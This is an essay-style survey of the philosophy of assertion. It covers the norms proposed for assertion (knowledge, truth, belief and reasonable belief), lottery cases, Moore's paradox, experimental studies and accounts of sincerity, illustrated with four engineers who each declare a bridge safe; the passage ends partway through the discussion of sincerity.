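# Truth-directed assertion: how sincere speech differs from saying what is acceptable

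## What is an assertion, and in what senses can it aim at truth?

An assertion is a speech act in which a speaker claims that something is the case, for instance that the last train has left. Philosophers commonly say that assertion "aims at truth", meaning that it has a special tie to truth. But people also assert things because an audience will welcome them. To a first approximation, the content of a truth-directed assertion depends on what the speaker takes to be true, whereas the content of accommodating speech depends on what the audience will accept.

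The study of assertion spans the philosophy of language, epistemology and ethics. Its modern history starts with the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished the content of a claim from the act of claiming it. The philosopher J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, placed this distinction within that theory. Since Timothy Williamson's "Knowing and Asserting" (1996), most of the debate has been about when a speaker may properly assert something.

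Four engineers, each at a separate meeting, say "The bridge is safe". The minutes of the four meetings would read the same, but the engineers differ in what they believe and why they speak. The believer has gone through the calculations and thinks the bridge is safe, while the liar has gone through the same calculations and thinks it is not. The bluffer has not checked and wants to sound competent. The pleaser says it because the chair wants to hear it, and would have said the opposite to a chair who wanted that.

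### Content and force

The engineers share a proposition, which is true if the bridge is safe and false if it is not. People can also believe, doubt or hope a proposition, so the liar can assert one that he disbelieves.

A person can utter a sentence that expresses a proposition without asserting that proposition. In *What Is Assertion*, MacFarlane (2011) notes that someone could say "Bill will close the window" to practise English pronunciation, to assert that Bill will close the window, or to request that Bill close it. Frege used the term "assertoric force" for what distinguishes the assertion from the other uses. Speakers can express the same content with different forces. They can ask whether the bridge is safe ("Is the bridge safe?") or suppose that it is for the sake of argument ("Suppose the bridge is safe"). A speaker who says "If the bridge is safe, we can open on Monday" asserts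 the whole conditional but leaves open whether the bridge is safe.

In *Assertion*, Geach (1965) gave the name "the Frege point" to the observation that a proposition can be asserted in one place and unasserted in another, yet remain recognisably the same proposition. Ordinary reasoning depends on this. From "If the bridge is safe, the company can open on Monday" and "The bridge is safe", it follows that the company can open on Monday. The inference holds only if "the bridge is safe" expresses the same thing inside the conditional, where nobody asserts it, as it does on its own.

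Austin also distinguished what a speaker does in saying something from what she brings about by saying it. He called acts of the first kind, such as asserting, asking and warning, illocutionary. Convincing, frightening and reassuring are perlocutionary acts, which depend on how the hearer reacts. When the pleaser says that the bridge is safe, she makes an ordinary assertion, but her only goal is the perlocutionary effect of pleasing the chair.

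No word or tone of voice can guarantee that an utterance is an assertion. Donald Davidson observed that if a language had a special sign for "I am really asserting this", actors, jokers and liars would use it too. So something other than the sentence must make an utterance an assertion, and philosophers disagree about what.

### Four families of accounts

Guiming Yang and Sanford Goldberg count six answers to the question of what an assertion is in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* (2017). One identifies assertion by its use of a declarative sentence, but MacFarlane's pronunciation exercise is a problem for this view. Another denies that there is any single, interesting act to define. The other four characterise assertion by its norms, its effects, its causes or the commitments it brings.

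Williamson's account is the leading normative one. It treats assertion as being like a move in a game, defined by the rule that applies to it. The rule has the form "One must: assert p only if p has C", where C might be truth, knowledge, justification or belief. The definition requires only that the speaker be subject to the rule, so a speaker who breaks it still makes an assertion, though an improper one. Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, raise a general difficulty for normative accounts. Much of the evidence for a knowledge norm consists of patterns in conversation, but we would equally expect those patterns if asserters merely represented themselves as knowing and were subject to the general norm against misleading people.

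Robert Stalnaker characterized assertion by its effect on a conversation. Participants in a conversation take certain propositions for granted, and these make up the common ground. Let c be the set of possible worlds in which everything in the common ground is true, and p the set of worlds in which the bridge is safe. Before the engineer speaks, c contains some worlds in which the bridge is safe and some in which it isn't. Her assertion is a proposal to shrink c to c ∩ p, and if nobody objects, the meeting goes on as though the bridge were safe. Participants need only accept a proposition for the purposes of the conversation, so the bridge's safety could enter the common ground even if nobody at the meeting believes it. As a definition, the account is too broad, because other moves also shrink c. Suppositions do, and so does a hotel concierge who tells arriving guests "We regret that the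 pool will be closed today", which informs them of the closure even though the sentence only presupposes it. To repair the account, Andreas Stokke has proposed that suppositions change a temporary, unofficial common ground, while assertions are proposals to change the official one.

An older tradition defines assertion by its cause. Frege called an assertion the outward sign of a judgement, and on the natural causal reading the speaker speaks because she has a belief and wants to pass it on. This describes the believer much better than the other three. On Kent Bach and Robert Harnish's looser account, to express a belief is to intend the hearer to take one's utterance as a reason to think one has it. This covers the liar, though perhaps not the witness who stonewalls by repeating a denial she has no hope anyone will believe. Pagin's own version does not require every utterance to have the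 right cause. Normally, when a sentence is uttered in declarative form with the usual intonation, the speaker says it partly because it is true, and the hearer becomes more confident of it. An utterance with those surface features counts as an assertion even when the speaker is lying or the hearer distrusts her.

Commitment accounts of assertion go back to the American pragmatist C. S. Peirce, who compared asserting to signing a contract, since the speaker becomes liable to penalties if what she said is false. According to Robert Brandom, the speaker must also defend her claim if someone legitimately challenges it, and her hearers gain a licence to assert whatever follows from it. Marsili, in *The definition of assertion* (2024), divides commitment into accountability, which is openness to criticism if the claim proves false, and discursive responsibility, which is the duty to show that the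 claim is true when properly challenged. A speaker can be accountable without having discursive responsibility. Suppose someone at a dinner knows that two absent colleagues have dull reasons for staying away, but remarks "I bet that they are in bed together". He can dismiss the question "How do you know?" because he presented the claim only as a guess, but he still deserves blame for the insinuation. Discursive responsibility can also occur without accountability, as when a debater defends a thesis that everyone knows she rejects. She has to answer challenges, but nobody may reproach her if the thesis is false.

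Pagin thinks commitment is not enough for assertion. A person who says "I hereby commit myself to the proposition that Socrates never existed" has taken on the responsibilities without, it seems, having claimed that Socrates never existed. Marsili largely shares this intuition and adds a condition. To assert p is to utter an expression whose content is p, thereby presenting p as true and undertaking both parts of the commitment to it. This mixed definition easily fits all four engineers. If the bridge falls, an inquiry can hold any of them responsible, and the pleaser could not defend herself by replying that she was only telling the chair what the chair wanted to hear.

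### Truth and winning

The best-known illustration of the idea of an aim comes from Michael Dummett's 1959 essay "Truth". A complete formal description of a board game lists the opening position and the legal moves, and sorts the final positions into two classes labelled "win" and "lose". A reader who did not already know those two words would miss the vital fact that players try to reach one class and avoid the other. A variant of chess in which each player tries to get checkmated would have the same formal description but be an entirely different game.

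Dummett thought that aiming at truth is part of the concept of truth, as aiming to win is part of the concept of winning. A theory may sort all statements into the true and the false, as Frege's did, and still leave out this aim. Someone who had learned only the classification would not yet have the concept of truth.

The comparison persuasively shows what a bare classification omits, but it is less clear about whose aim is in question. A chess player who has been bribed to lose does not change what counts as winning. Dummett's later formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* quote from his 1973 book, is more careful. It says that a person asserts something by speaking in a way that deliberately conveys the impression of having "the overriding intention of saying something true". A speaker can convey this impression without having the intention. Marsili's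 *Truth and assertion* (2018) similarly distinguishes the purported aim of a practice, which its conventions fix, from the personal aim of someone taking part. A player whose personal aim is to bore her opponent into a stalemate can achieve it without winning.

### Four senses of "aims at truth"

The phrase "assertion aims at truth" can mean at least four things once we distinguish the aims of the practice from those of the speaker. It can mean that a rule requires assertions to be true, that truth is the condition for an assertion's success, that the practice of asserting has the function of spreading truths, or that the speaker's motive is to say something true.

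A rule sets a condition for permissible action. If a truth rule governs assertion, an engineer may say "The bridge is safe" only if the bridge is safe. Philosophers dispute whether the rule requires truth or something else, such as knowledge or reasonable belief. On any of these views, the rule applies even to speakers who have never thought about it, much as a speed limit applies to an inattentive driver.

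Failing to meet a success condition does not break a rule. In Marsili's football example, a penalty kick succeeds if the ball goes in, but a player who misses commits no foul. Speech act theorists similarly say that assertion has a word-to-world direction of fit, meaning that the words are supposed to match the world. With a command, the hearer is supposed to change the world to match the words. Direction of fit also gives some substance to the phrase "presenting as true", which Pagin and Marsili, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, find unclear by itself: to present a proposition as true is to perform an act that counts as correct only if the proposition is true. Conjectures and guesses also meet that description, so this kind of truth-aim cannot by itself distinguish assertion from related speech acts.

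The function of assertion is what the practice as a whole does for the people who take part in it, which is to let them get information from one another that they could not gather alone. According to Marsili, part of the mechanism is that speakers lose their reputation as informants when they make false claims, and the threat of this loss helps keep assertion useful for sharing information. A particular assertion can succeed without serving this function, as when an engineer correctly says that a bridge is safe but no one in the room is listening.

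Motive is a fact about the individual speaker on the particular occasion. It concerns why she said this and not something else.

The four engineers' assertions are equally directed at truth in three senses. Whatever rule governs assertion applies to all four engineers, including those who break it. Their assertions also have the same success condition, which doesn't depend on the speaker's state of mind. The liar's and the believer's assertions both succeed if the bridge is sound, and both fail if hidden corrosion has damaged the cables. As for function, each engineer speaks within a practice in which people generally rely on what engineers tell them, and the people at each meeting may open the bridge because of what they heard.

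They differ in motive. The bluffer and the pleaser choose their words without caring whether the bridge is safe. The liar has to keep track of what he takes to be the truth in order to say the opposite, and the philosopher Harry Frankfurt built his notion of bullshit on this difference. The believer's motive isn't settled by her belief, since she might be speaking only because her contract requires a verdict by noon.

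Assertion can therefore aim at truth, in any of the senses that concern rule, success or function, even when a given speaker is not trying to say something true. A person can also care about the truth without asserting anything. An engineer who cares only whether the bridge will hold, for example, may spend the meeting asking questions.

The senses are distinct, but in the long run the function of assertion depends on speakers' motives, or at least on speakers behaving as though they had them. Suppose it became common knowledge in the company that engineers always declare a bridge safe when this particular chair presides. Hearing it would no longer make listeners more confident that the bridge was safe. The sentence would become a courtesy, like the "Dear" in a letter to a stranger, and one could reasonably doubt whether anyone who said it was still asserting anything. An engineer can please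 the chair by calling a bridge safe only because most engineers, most of the time, don't speak just to please.

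## Is truth a rule for assertion or its goal?

Suppose the believer among the four engineers has carefully checked the calculations and inspected the cables, and she says "The bridge is safe". But corrosion that no inspection would have revealed has weakened the cables, so what she says is false. Her assertion has failed, but philosophers disagree about whether she has also broken a rule.

The candidate rules share the form that Williamson (1996) proposed:

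- Knowledge rule: One must: assert p only if one knows that p.
- Truth rule: One must: assert p only if p is true.
- Belief rule: One must: assert p only if one believes that p.
- Reasonable-belief rule: One must: assert p only if it is reasonable for one to believe that p.

Williamson defends the knowledge rule, the most demanding of the four. A person knows something only if it is true, she believes it and she has good grounds for it, so a speaker who obeys the knowledge rule obeys the others too. The truth and belief rules are independent. A liar who is wrong about the facts may accidentally say something true, and so obey the truth rule while breaking the belief rule. The engineer with the corroded cables obeys the belief rule but breaks the truth rule. Philosophers call the knowledge and truth rules "factive" because they permit only true assertions, and call the other two "non-factive".

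A speaker who breaks the rule may still be doing the right thing overall. *Norms of Speech Acts*, a survey of the rules proposed for assertion and related acts, gives the example of someone who makes a false assertion to save a life. On Williamson's view, the moral duty overrides the knowledge rule. The "must" in the rule therefore concerns only whether an assertion is proper as an assertion, not whether it is kind, polite or useful.

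### Lottery tickets

Williamson argues for the knowledge rule from three patterns in the way people talk, one of which concerns lotteries. A lottery with a million tickets and one prize has been drawn, but the organisers have not announced the result. A ticket holder tells a friend, "My ticket didn't win". Her claim is true, and the odds in its favour are 999,999 to one, yet many people feel that she isn't entitled to say this flatly. The truth rule permits her claim, so it can't explain this reaction. She doesn't seem to need a higher probability either, since making the lottery larger would not help. If she had read the winning number in a newspaper, she could say that her ticket had lost, even though the chance of a misprint may well exceed one in a million.

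The knowledge rule explains the difference if a newspaper report can give someone knowledge of the result and the odds alone cannot. Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, sets out the reasoning for a speaker called Susan, who knows only the odds. She does not know that Andrew's ticket has lost, so she should not assert that it has.

Defenders of the truth rule explain the fault differently. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, combines the truth rule with general norms of conversation, like those the philosopher Paul Grice described, which apply to every speech act. Such an explanation might be that the ticket holder's remark is true but misleads her friend about her evidence. The friend already knows that any given ticket has almost certainly lost, so if the ticket holder announces that hers has, the friend will assume that she has further evidence, perhaps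 a tip from the organisers.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, doubt that lottery assertions are always improper. In their example, Miriam holds one of 2,000 tickets and says that she has entered the lottery instead of saving for retirement. Lucy exclaims, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This seems perfectly reasonable, though Lucy's only evidence is the odds. Weiner's approach helps to explain why. Nobody would suspect Lucy of having inside information, and Miriam needs to be reminded of the odds. If so, lottery assertions are improper only when they suggest better evidence than the speaker has, and they give little support to a knowledge rule.

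### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining but I don't believe it", even though the sentence is not a contradiction. If it is raining and Sam believes the day is dry, anyone else can truthfully say, "It is raining but Sam doesn't believe it", but Sam would sound absurd saying it of himself. "It is raining but I don't know that it is" sounds just as bad.

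The knowledge rule gives a neat explanation of both sentences. Let p be the proposition that it is raining, and write Kp for "Sam knows that p". To assert "p, but I don't know that p" properly, Sam would have to know the whole conjunction:

K(p and not-Kp)

Someone who knows a conjunction knows each part of it, so Sam would have to know that it is raining. But whatever a person knows is true, so it would also have to be true that he does not know it is raining. The version with "believe" fails in much the same way, because knowing that it is raining involves believing it. So Sam could never properly assert either sentence.

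The other rules do less well on their own. The truth rule permits both sentences whenever they are true. The belief rule explains the problem with "I don't believe it" reasonably well, since Sam could obey the rule only by believing both that it is raining and that he doesn't believe it is. But it doesn't explain the problem with "I don't know it", because people often believe things they realise they don't know.

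Mandelkern and Dorst reply with a quiz show. The host asks when the Seven Years' War began, the contestant says she doesn't know, and the host tells her to guess. She says, "The war started in 1760", which is an acceptable answer in a quiz, though the date is wrong. But she can't say, "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did". According to the knowledge rule, this is improper because she is asserting something she doesn't know. Yet she was already doing that when she gave the plain answer, which sounded fine.

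Inferring a rule of assertion from these sentences would also make the rule too strict. "John will bring Indian food, but I'm not completely confident that he will" sounds wrong, and so does "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost". If such oddities revealed the rule, it would require absolute certainty, and people could rarely assert even ordinary things, such as where they had parked. Mandelkern and Dorst tentatively suggest a different requirement, Epistemic Posturing, under which a speaker must act as if she were absolutely certain of p while asserting it. She can stop acting that way in her next sentence, so the contestant may answer 1760 and then add that she is only guessing.

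Mandelkern and Dorst compare this with giving orders. It is odd to say "Close the door! I don't know if you will", yet no rule restricts orders to those the speaker knows others will obey. A kidnapped person can properly shout "Let me go!" without knowing whether the kidnapper will. The two concede that they cannot say why a posturing norm for assertion should exist, and that for now the norm merely summarises their observations. Williamson's derivation is more illuminating where it applies, but it covers only some of the sentences that sound absurd.

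### "How do you know?"

If someone says that the shop has closed, a listener can almost always properly ask "How do you know?" The question presupposes that the speaker knows, although she spoke only about the shop. She can't dismiss it by saying that she never claimed to know. If she retreats to "Well, I think it has closed", she has replaced her assertion with a weaker one. Williamson adds that challenges become more aggressive as the listener questions the speaker's authority more openly, from "How do you know?" through "Do you know that?" to "You don't know that!" According to the knowledge rule, the speaker's authority to assert something is her knowledge of it.

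In *Evidence and Argument*, Turri extends the pattern to how people ask for assertions and decline to make them. People answer "Do you know what time it is?" the same way they answer "What time is it?" Someone who can't say how many quarts are in a litre can answer "Sorry, I don't know", though the question was about units of volume and not about her. Turri explains her answer as a report that she lacks the standing to answer the question.

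The best reply is that these conversational habits depend on context. In one exchange that Mandelkern and Dorst describe, Mark asks what John will bring for dinner, and Liam says he doesn't know. When pressed for what he thinks, Liam says, "He'll get Indian. That's his favorite, after all." It would be absurd for Mark to ask how Liam knows, since Liam has just said he doesn't. Also, "How do you know?" may often be just a casual request for reasons.

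The ways hearers challenge assertions also seem to point towards belief. A hearer can respond to a plain assertion with "Are you sure?" or "Do you know that?", but "Do you think that?" sounds strange. Mandelkern and Dorst infer that hearers take the speaker's belief for granted, but not knowledge or certainty. The pattern fits their view well, though a defender of the knowledge rule might say that hearers have little reason to ask about belief because it is the condition speakers most often meet.

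### Predictions and best guesses

Predictions are a problem for the knowledge rule. People say "It will be dry by noon" when they have decent evidence but could not claim to know. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Weiner treats predictions and retrodictions (inferences about the past) as acceptable assertions of things the speaker does not know. The truth rule fits predictions better, since a prediction can be criticized for not coming true. Its defenders can also derive a demand for evidence from it, because a person who wants to say only what is true needs some indication of what is true. They can use this demand to answer the objection that the truth rule permits lucky hunches.

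Mandelkern and Dorst go much further than Weiner and hold that a speaker may assert something she thinks is probably false. They give a series of examples in which the assertion is less and less likely to be true. Liam is 55 per cent confident that John will bring Indian food, with the rest of his confidence spread over Chinese, Thai and Italian, and he may say "He'll bring Indian". A host with 98 acceptances, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of falling through, may say that 98 guests will come, although the probability that they all do is 0.99 to the power of 98, or about 37 per cent. If Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues have one each, someone asked who will win may answer "It'll be Claire", with only a 25 per cent chance of being right.

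Mandelkern and Dorst argue that these speakers are not leaving out a silent "I think". "I think that Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Joe will win, but I don't know" does not. If the second sentence contained a hidden "I think", the two should sound equally good.

Their own rule is to say the strongest thing one believes about the question at hand, and they count something as believed when it follows from one's best guess. A good guess balances accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring something for dinner" is almost sure to be true, but Mark learns nothing from it, so Liam does better to risk a more specific answer. How much risk is acceptable depends on the conversation. For example, a speaker who is unsure whether the bank is open should not say "The bank is open" to a customer who urgently needs to deposit a cheque.

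The view needs this flexibility, because an engineer who is 55 per cent confident should not say "The bridge is safe". But the flexibility also makes the view hard to refute, since its defenders can say that the context demands more accuracy whenever the rule seems too weak. Defenders of the knowledge rule can similarly say that an apparent counterexample is a prediction or a guess, not an assertion. *Norms of Speech Acts* identifies the resulting circularity, in which theorists often use the rule they prefer to decide which utterances count as assertions, and then test the rule against those utterances. Mandelkern and Dorst try to avoid this circularity by studying all communicative uses of declarative sentences, a class they can specify without mentioning any rule. But a narrower class might still have a stronger rule, as the bridge case suggests.

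### The unlucky assertion

The corroded bridge raises a different problem, about luck. Marsili gives a less alarming version. Francesca keeps an inherited rock collection, which includes a meteorite, in a very secure safe. Over drinks, a friend asks whether she owns any meteorites, and she says she has a tiny one at home. Without her knowledge, thieves had emptied the safe that afternoon.

Francesca's answer seems faulty because it was false, and she should correct it once she learns of the theft. The pragmatist philosopher Huw Price likewise treats falsity as a fault distinct from insincerity and from lack of justification. Yet Francesca also seems to have done nothing she shouldn't have done. She had every reason to believe her answer, and it would be unfair to reproach her for it. The factive rules explain why her answer was faulty, but they also make it impermissible. The non-factive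 rules permit it, but under them nothing is wrong with what she said.

Defenders of factive rules usually answer that Francesca broke the rule but has an excuse: she reasonably thought she was following it, so nobody should blame her. Williamson's supporters add that people need excuses only when they have broken a rule. Keith DeRose similarly distinguishes primary from secondary propriety. Francesca's assertion is improper in the primary sense because it breaks the rule, but proper in the secondary sense because she reasonably believes that she is following the rule.

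Critics find this too convenient. It explains why we do not blame Francesca, but not our stronger impression that she was entitled to answer as she did. In *Assertion, Knowledge, and Lotteries*, Kvanvig concludes that knowledge is not the norm of assertion, and his alternative requires justified belief. On that view Francesca needs no excuse, but we still have to explain what was wrong with her false answer.

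### Truth as the aim

Marsili's solution is to distinguish what makes an assertion successful from what makes it permissible. On his account, Francesca's assertion was permissible but unsuccessful. Assertion aims at truth, but the rule that governs it is non-factive, meaning that it does not require the assertion to be true. He does not commit to a particular rule, but he suggests one that requires reasonable belief, because a speaker can rationally try to say something true only by saying what it is reasonable for her to believe.

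He offers a test to show that truth is an aim. If a competent and careful person can typically try to meet a condition and fail, the condition is probably an aim. A good footballer often tries to score from a penalty and misses, but a competent chess player hardly ever tries to move a bishop diagonally and fails. Careful people quite often try to say what is true and fail, as Francesca did, so truth looks like an aim.

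Some rules appear to fail the test. Basketball teams must move the ball into the opposing half within eight seconds, and players who are trying to obey this rule sometimes break it. Marsili answers that these players are putting winning first. If they cared most about the rule, they could attempt a riskier pass or let the other team have the ball. In football, a ball can hit a player's hand by accident, but the version of the handball rule that Marsili cites forbids only deliberate contact. He thinks this is typical, because it would be unfair to punish people for violations they could not help.

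The test is suggestive but not decisive. Some rules can be broken by people who are trying to follow them, as when a driver with a faulty speedometer exceeds the speed limit. The answer about basketball is also open to an objection, because a speaker who cared above all about never saying anything false could keep quiet, just as the players could surrender the ball. Marsili might reply that such caution would end nearly all assertion. The test also fails to single out truth. Francesca could equally have tried to say only what she knew and failed, so by the same reasoning knowledge might be the aim.

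John Turri, a leading defender of the knowledge rule, criticized the proposal in 2020. He argued that there was no puzzle to solve, since the two reactions to unlucky assertions do not contradict each other. Marsili replied the following year. He agreed that the reactions are consistent, as his solution requires, but said the puzzle was how a single account could accommodate both.

Turri also argued that a factive account can accommodate both more simply, because it doesn't need an extra hypothesis about aims. Every additional hypothesis that is less than certain lowers the probability of the whole theory. Marsili replies that each side makes one assumption about how truth bears on assertion, since one side treats truth as a rule and the other treats it as an aim. This slightly understates what his own side assumes, because it also needs a non-factive rule. But the factive side needs a theory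 of excuses, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either.

Turri's remaining claim is that a wide range of evidence favours factive rules. Marsili responds that critics have built an equally impressive case against them, and that Turri has not addressed the test. Marsili concludes only that the truth-aim account explains the conflicting reactions and remains a serious rival to the knowledge rule. That conclusion seems fair. The account's main advantage is that it can explain what went wrong for Francesca without implying that she did anything wrong.

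### What ordinary speakers judge

If these rules belong to a practice that ordinary speakers have mastered, those speakers' judgements should be evidence of what the rules are. Turri began the experimental work on adults in 2013. *The truth about assertion and retraction*, a review by Kneer and Marsili, describes the first of his six experiments. Maria collects watches, and her inventory wrongly lists a 1990 Rolex Submariner. At dinner a guest asks whether she has one. Asked whether she should say that she does, participants overwhelmingly answered no, as a factive rule predicts. Turri reports that across these studies almost nobody objected to a well-supported assertion when it was true.

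His later work tried to isolate the effect of knowledge. In studies with more than nine hundred adults, participants read about people in various jobs deciding whether to write something down. In one story, Christina, a barista, sees a pattern in her supplier's shipments which strongly suggests that the latest coffee contains no traces of pine nuts. Participants judged whether she should say so on the menu, which customers with severe allergies will read. They also judged whether the claim was true, whether she believed it, had good evidence for it and knew it, and how much was at stake. Their judgements about knowledge had the greatest influence on whether they thought she should write it.

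Another study varied knowledge directly. An employee asks Mallory, a market manager, whether avocados contain vitamin K, and she either knows that they do or doesn't. Nearly everyone thought that Mallory should say yes when she knew, and hardly anyone thought so when she didn't. Turri reports that knowledge multiplied the odds of a favourable judgement by nearly 350, but he confuses odds with probabilities when he restates this as people being 35,000 per cent more likely to approve. If 5 per cent approved of an assertion made without knowledge, multiplying the odds by 350 would raise approval to about 95 per cent, which is still an enormous nineteenfold increase.

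Participants might have assumed that when Mallory didn't know the claim was true, she also lacked belief or evidence. Turri's follow-up studies therefore specified that she believed the claim in both versions, or had evidence for it in both, and the large difference remained. In another experiment, Alicia examines the water at a beach that is safe for swimming, although a botched official test indicated otherwise. Participants thought she should tell other bathers it was safe if they were told that she knew this, but not if they were told only that she thought so or was certain.

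These results rule out the view that any belief, however ill-founded, is enough for assertion. They separate knowledge from reasonable belief less clearly. Saying that Mallory has evidence but does not know strongly suggests to readers that her evidence is not very good. Similarly, looking at the sea is a poor way to find out whether it is clean, so readers told that Alicia "knows" may suppose she has a better method.

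The Rolex experiment has a different weakness, namely the word "should". If someone is about to drink from a bottle labelled "gin" that actually contains poison, there is a clear sense in which she should not drink it, though she would be blameless if she did. Participants who know that Maria's inventory is wrong may mean only that saying yes would turn out badly. In that case their answers fit truth as an aim just as well as truth as a rule. Marsili and Alex Wiegmann pressed this objection in 2021, in a paper called *Should I say that?*

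Other researchers' findings conflict with Turri's. Markus Kneer in 2018, and Kevin Reuter and Peter Brössel in 2019, found that people require a speaker to have a justified belief but do not require truth or knowledge. Kneer's 2021 study in the United States, Germany and Japan supported the same conclusion. *Norms of Speech Acts* also interprets the criticism of Turri's experiments as favouring a non-factive norm.

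Turri has also cited animals and young children in support of the knowledge rule. Some sparrows and paper wasps have markings that signal fighting ability, and rivals attack those whose markings exaggerate it. Three- and four-year-olds prefer informants who have been reliable. Kneer and Marsili answer that animals that punish false signals would at most be following a truth rule. A ground squirrel would also break a knowledge rule if it mistook the wind for a predator and gave the alarm when a real one happened to be nearby. The studies did not test whether the children were tracking truth, knowledge or justified belief.

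After reviewing this work, Kneer and Marsili conclude that people do not expect speakers to assert only truths, and that truth is better understood as a standard of success. The evidence now somewhat favors that view. But people's answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, so experiments that used a factive phrasing of "should" and those that asked about permission may not have measured the same thing.

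### Is any norm special to assertion?

All of this assumes that assertion has a rule of its own. Greenberg argues in *There Is No (Sui Generis) Norm of Assertion* that the evidence does not support this. He explains the evidence using only the undisputed general norm that one should not act on epistemically faulty beliefs, meaning beliefs that are false, poorly supported or otherwise short of whatever standard is appropriate.

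His example from outside conversation is Theresa May's decision to call an early British general election in 2017. A critic could object to her goal, a larger majority for the Brexit negotiations, or say that she lacked sufficient evidence that she would win one. The second objection criticises the decision, though it concerns the belief behind it. A passer-by who sincerely tells a tourist that the station is round the corner is also acting on a belief. If he has no good reason to hold it, he shouldn't say what he does, just as May shouldn't have called the election without sufficient evidence.

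Each candidate rule for assertion then has a counterpart for action. If people should act only on what they know, lottery assertions and Moore's sentences are improper because the speaker would be acting on a belief that is not knowledge. "How do you know?" is a fair question for the same reason. If the correct standard is truth or justification, Greenberg can use that instead. Much of the debate can therefore continue as a debate about the standards for action.

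Jessica Brown has objected that the standards for speaking and for other action can diverge. In her example, Sally checks a timetable and believes that the next train is an express. She would mildly prefer an express, so her evidence is good enough for her to board. But a stranger tells her that he must catch an express, and it seems she is not in a position to tell him that the next train is one. Greenberg replies that boarding and telling are different actions with different stakes. If Sally were the one in a hurry, her evidence might be good enough for telling the stranger but not for boarding.

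The account applies only to sincere assertions, which Greenberg counts as an advantage. Someone who lies to Nazis about the people hiding under her floorboards may be deceiving them, but it would be bizarre to complain that she did not know what she said. This seems right about liars, but the account has more trouble with the bluffing engineer. He has formed no belief about the bridge, yet the obvious thing to say to him is "You shouldn't have said that if you didn't know." Greenberg could classify his fault as misleading people about what he has checked. But the complaint sounds the same when we make it to a careless believer, and a rule that covers every assertion would explain why.

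### Obeying the rule in order to please

Whichever rule is correct, a speaker can obey it without caring about the truth. Suppose the bridge is sound and the pleaser knows this from going through the calculations, but she tells the chair so only because the chair wants to hear it. Her assertion is true, and she believes it, has excellent grounds for it and knows it to be true, so she satisfies all four rules. She also achieves the aim that Marsili assigns to assertion. The rules require a speaker to be in a certain position before she asserts something, and the pleaser happens to be in that position.

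Two of the proposals come closer to taking the pleaser's motive into account. Turri favours a stricter version of the knowledge rule, which requires an assertion to express the speaker's knowledge. His target is a speaker who knows that what he says is true, but whose remark expresses only confusion or a desire to embarrass. The pleaser may fall short of this standard too, depending on what it takes to express knowledge. For Greenberg, the speaker has to be acting on her belief in what she asserts. The pleaser is acting on her belief about the chair, and her belief about the bridge doesn't affect what she says. She may not have broken Greenberg's norm, though, because it forbids acting on faulty beliefs and her belief about the chair may be accurate. Whether she is sincere is a separate question, and believing what she says may not be enough for sincerity.

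## What makes an assertion sincere?

The pleaser who knows that the bridge is safe is sincere by the standard philosophical criterion. John Searle proposed in 1969 that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what she asserts. He was applying a general scheme in which each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, and the act is sincere when the speaker is in that state. Assertions express beliefs, promises express intentions, and thanks express gratitude. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, calls this conception "Sincerity as Showing", because a sincere assertion shows the hearer a belief that the speaker has.

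The criterion handles simple cases well. It counts the believer as sincere, but not the liar or the bluffer, who has no opinion about the bridge. The engineer who overlooked the hidden corrosion was wrong but sincere. The criterion also leads quickly to the belief rule for assertion. Ball's *Deriving the Norm of Assertion* examines an argument by Frank Hindriks, which starts from the idea that in situations of normal trust, people may express an attitude only if they have it. Since asserting something expresses a belief in it, they may assert only what they believe.

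An assertion can be insincere only if a speaker can express a belief she doesn't have. In one ordinary sense of "express", she can't. A smile, for example, expresses happiness in this sense only if the person is happy. Eriksson therefore finds a weaker notion from the philosopher Wayne Davis more suitable. It requires a speaker to indicate the belief on purpose but not to have it, so it covers liars, as Bach and Harnish's account of expression does. Someone who reaches for her overcoat may give observers a reason to think she believes it is raining, but she expresses that belief only if she means to indicate it.

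### Being wrong about one's own beliefs

Searle's criterion depends on what the speaker actually believes, and people can be wrong about their own beliefs. To adapt an example of Eriksson's, suppose Paul says that his girlfriend is not having an affair. He would tell himself the same, and he thinks he believes it. But he has stopped asking where she spends her evenings and never comes home early without phoning first. His friends rightly conclude that deep down he believes she is having an affair. By Searle's criterion Paul is insincere, yet he is not trying to hide anything from the people he talks to.

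People can also have beliefs they are unaware of. *Problems of Sincerity* (Moran 2005) describes a man with a repressed belief that he is a coward. He thinks he doesn't believe this, but for reasons of his own he tells someone that he is a coward. He believes what he says, so he is sincere by Searle's criterion. Eriksson has a similar case in which the dishonesty is plainer. Sara wants to stop production at an ice-cream factory, and the guards will only let her in if they think she loves vanilla ice cream. She likes it without realising. Since she tells the guards how delicious it is while thinking she dislikes it, it would be odd to praise her for her sincerity.

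Such mistakes may be common where they matter most. *Substantial Self-Knowledge and the Necessity of Avowal* quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel as saying that if people's attitudes consist less in what they sincerely avow than in their overall patterns of action and reaction, then people know fairly well what they think of April's weather but know only poorly the attitudes that are morally central to their lives.

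A defender of Searle can maintain that Paul is insincere without knowing it, while Sara is sincere but devious. Eriksson thinks that people's intuitions about these cases differ too much to settle the matter. The defence still has a problem, because calling someone insincere is usually a criticism, and it is hard to see what Paul's listeners could blame him for.

### What the speaker takes herself to believe

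An obvious repair is D. H. Mellor's 1978 proposal that to assert something sincerely is to say what one believes one believes. On this view, Paul is sincere and the man with the repressed belief is insincere. Ridge (2006), in *Sincerity and Expressivism*, also allows for mistakes about what a speech act expresses. On his account, a speaker is sincere exactly when she thinks she has whatever attitude she takes her words to express. Eriksson illustrates this with Elvis, who thinks that "Sorry" expresses shame, although it expresses regret. After offending Priscilla, Elvis feels shame but no regret, and he says "Sorry". He has chosen the word he thinks fits his feelings, so it would be harsh to call him insincere.

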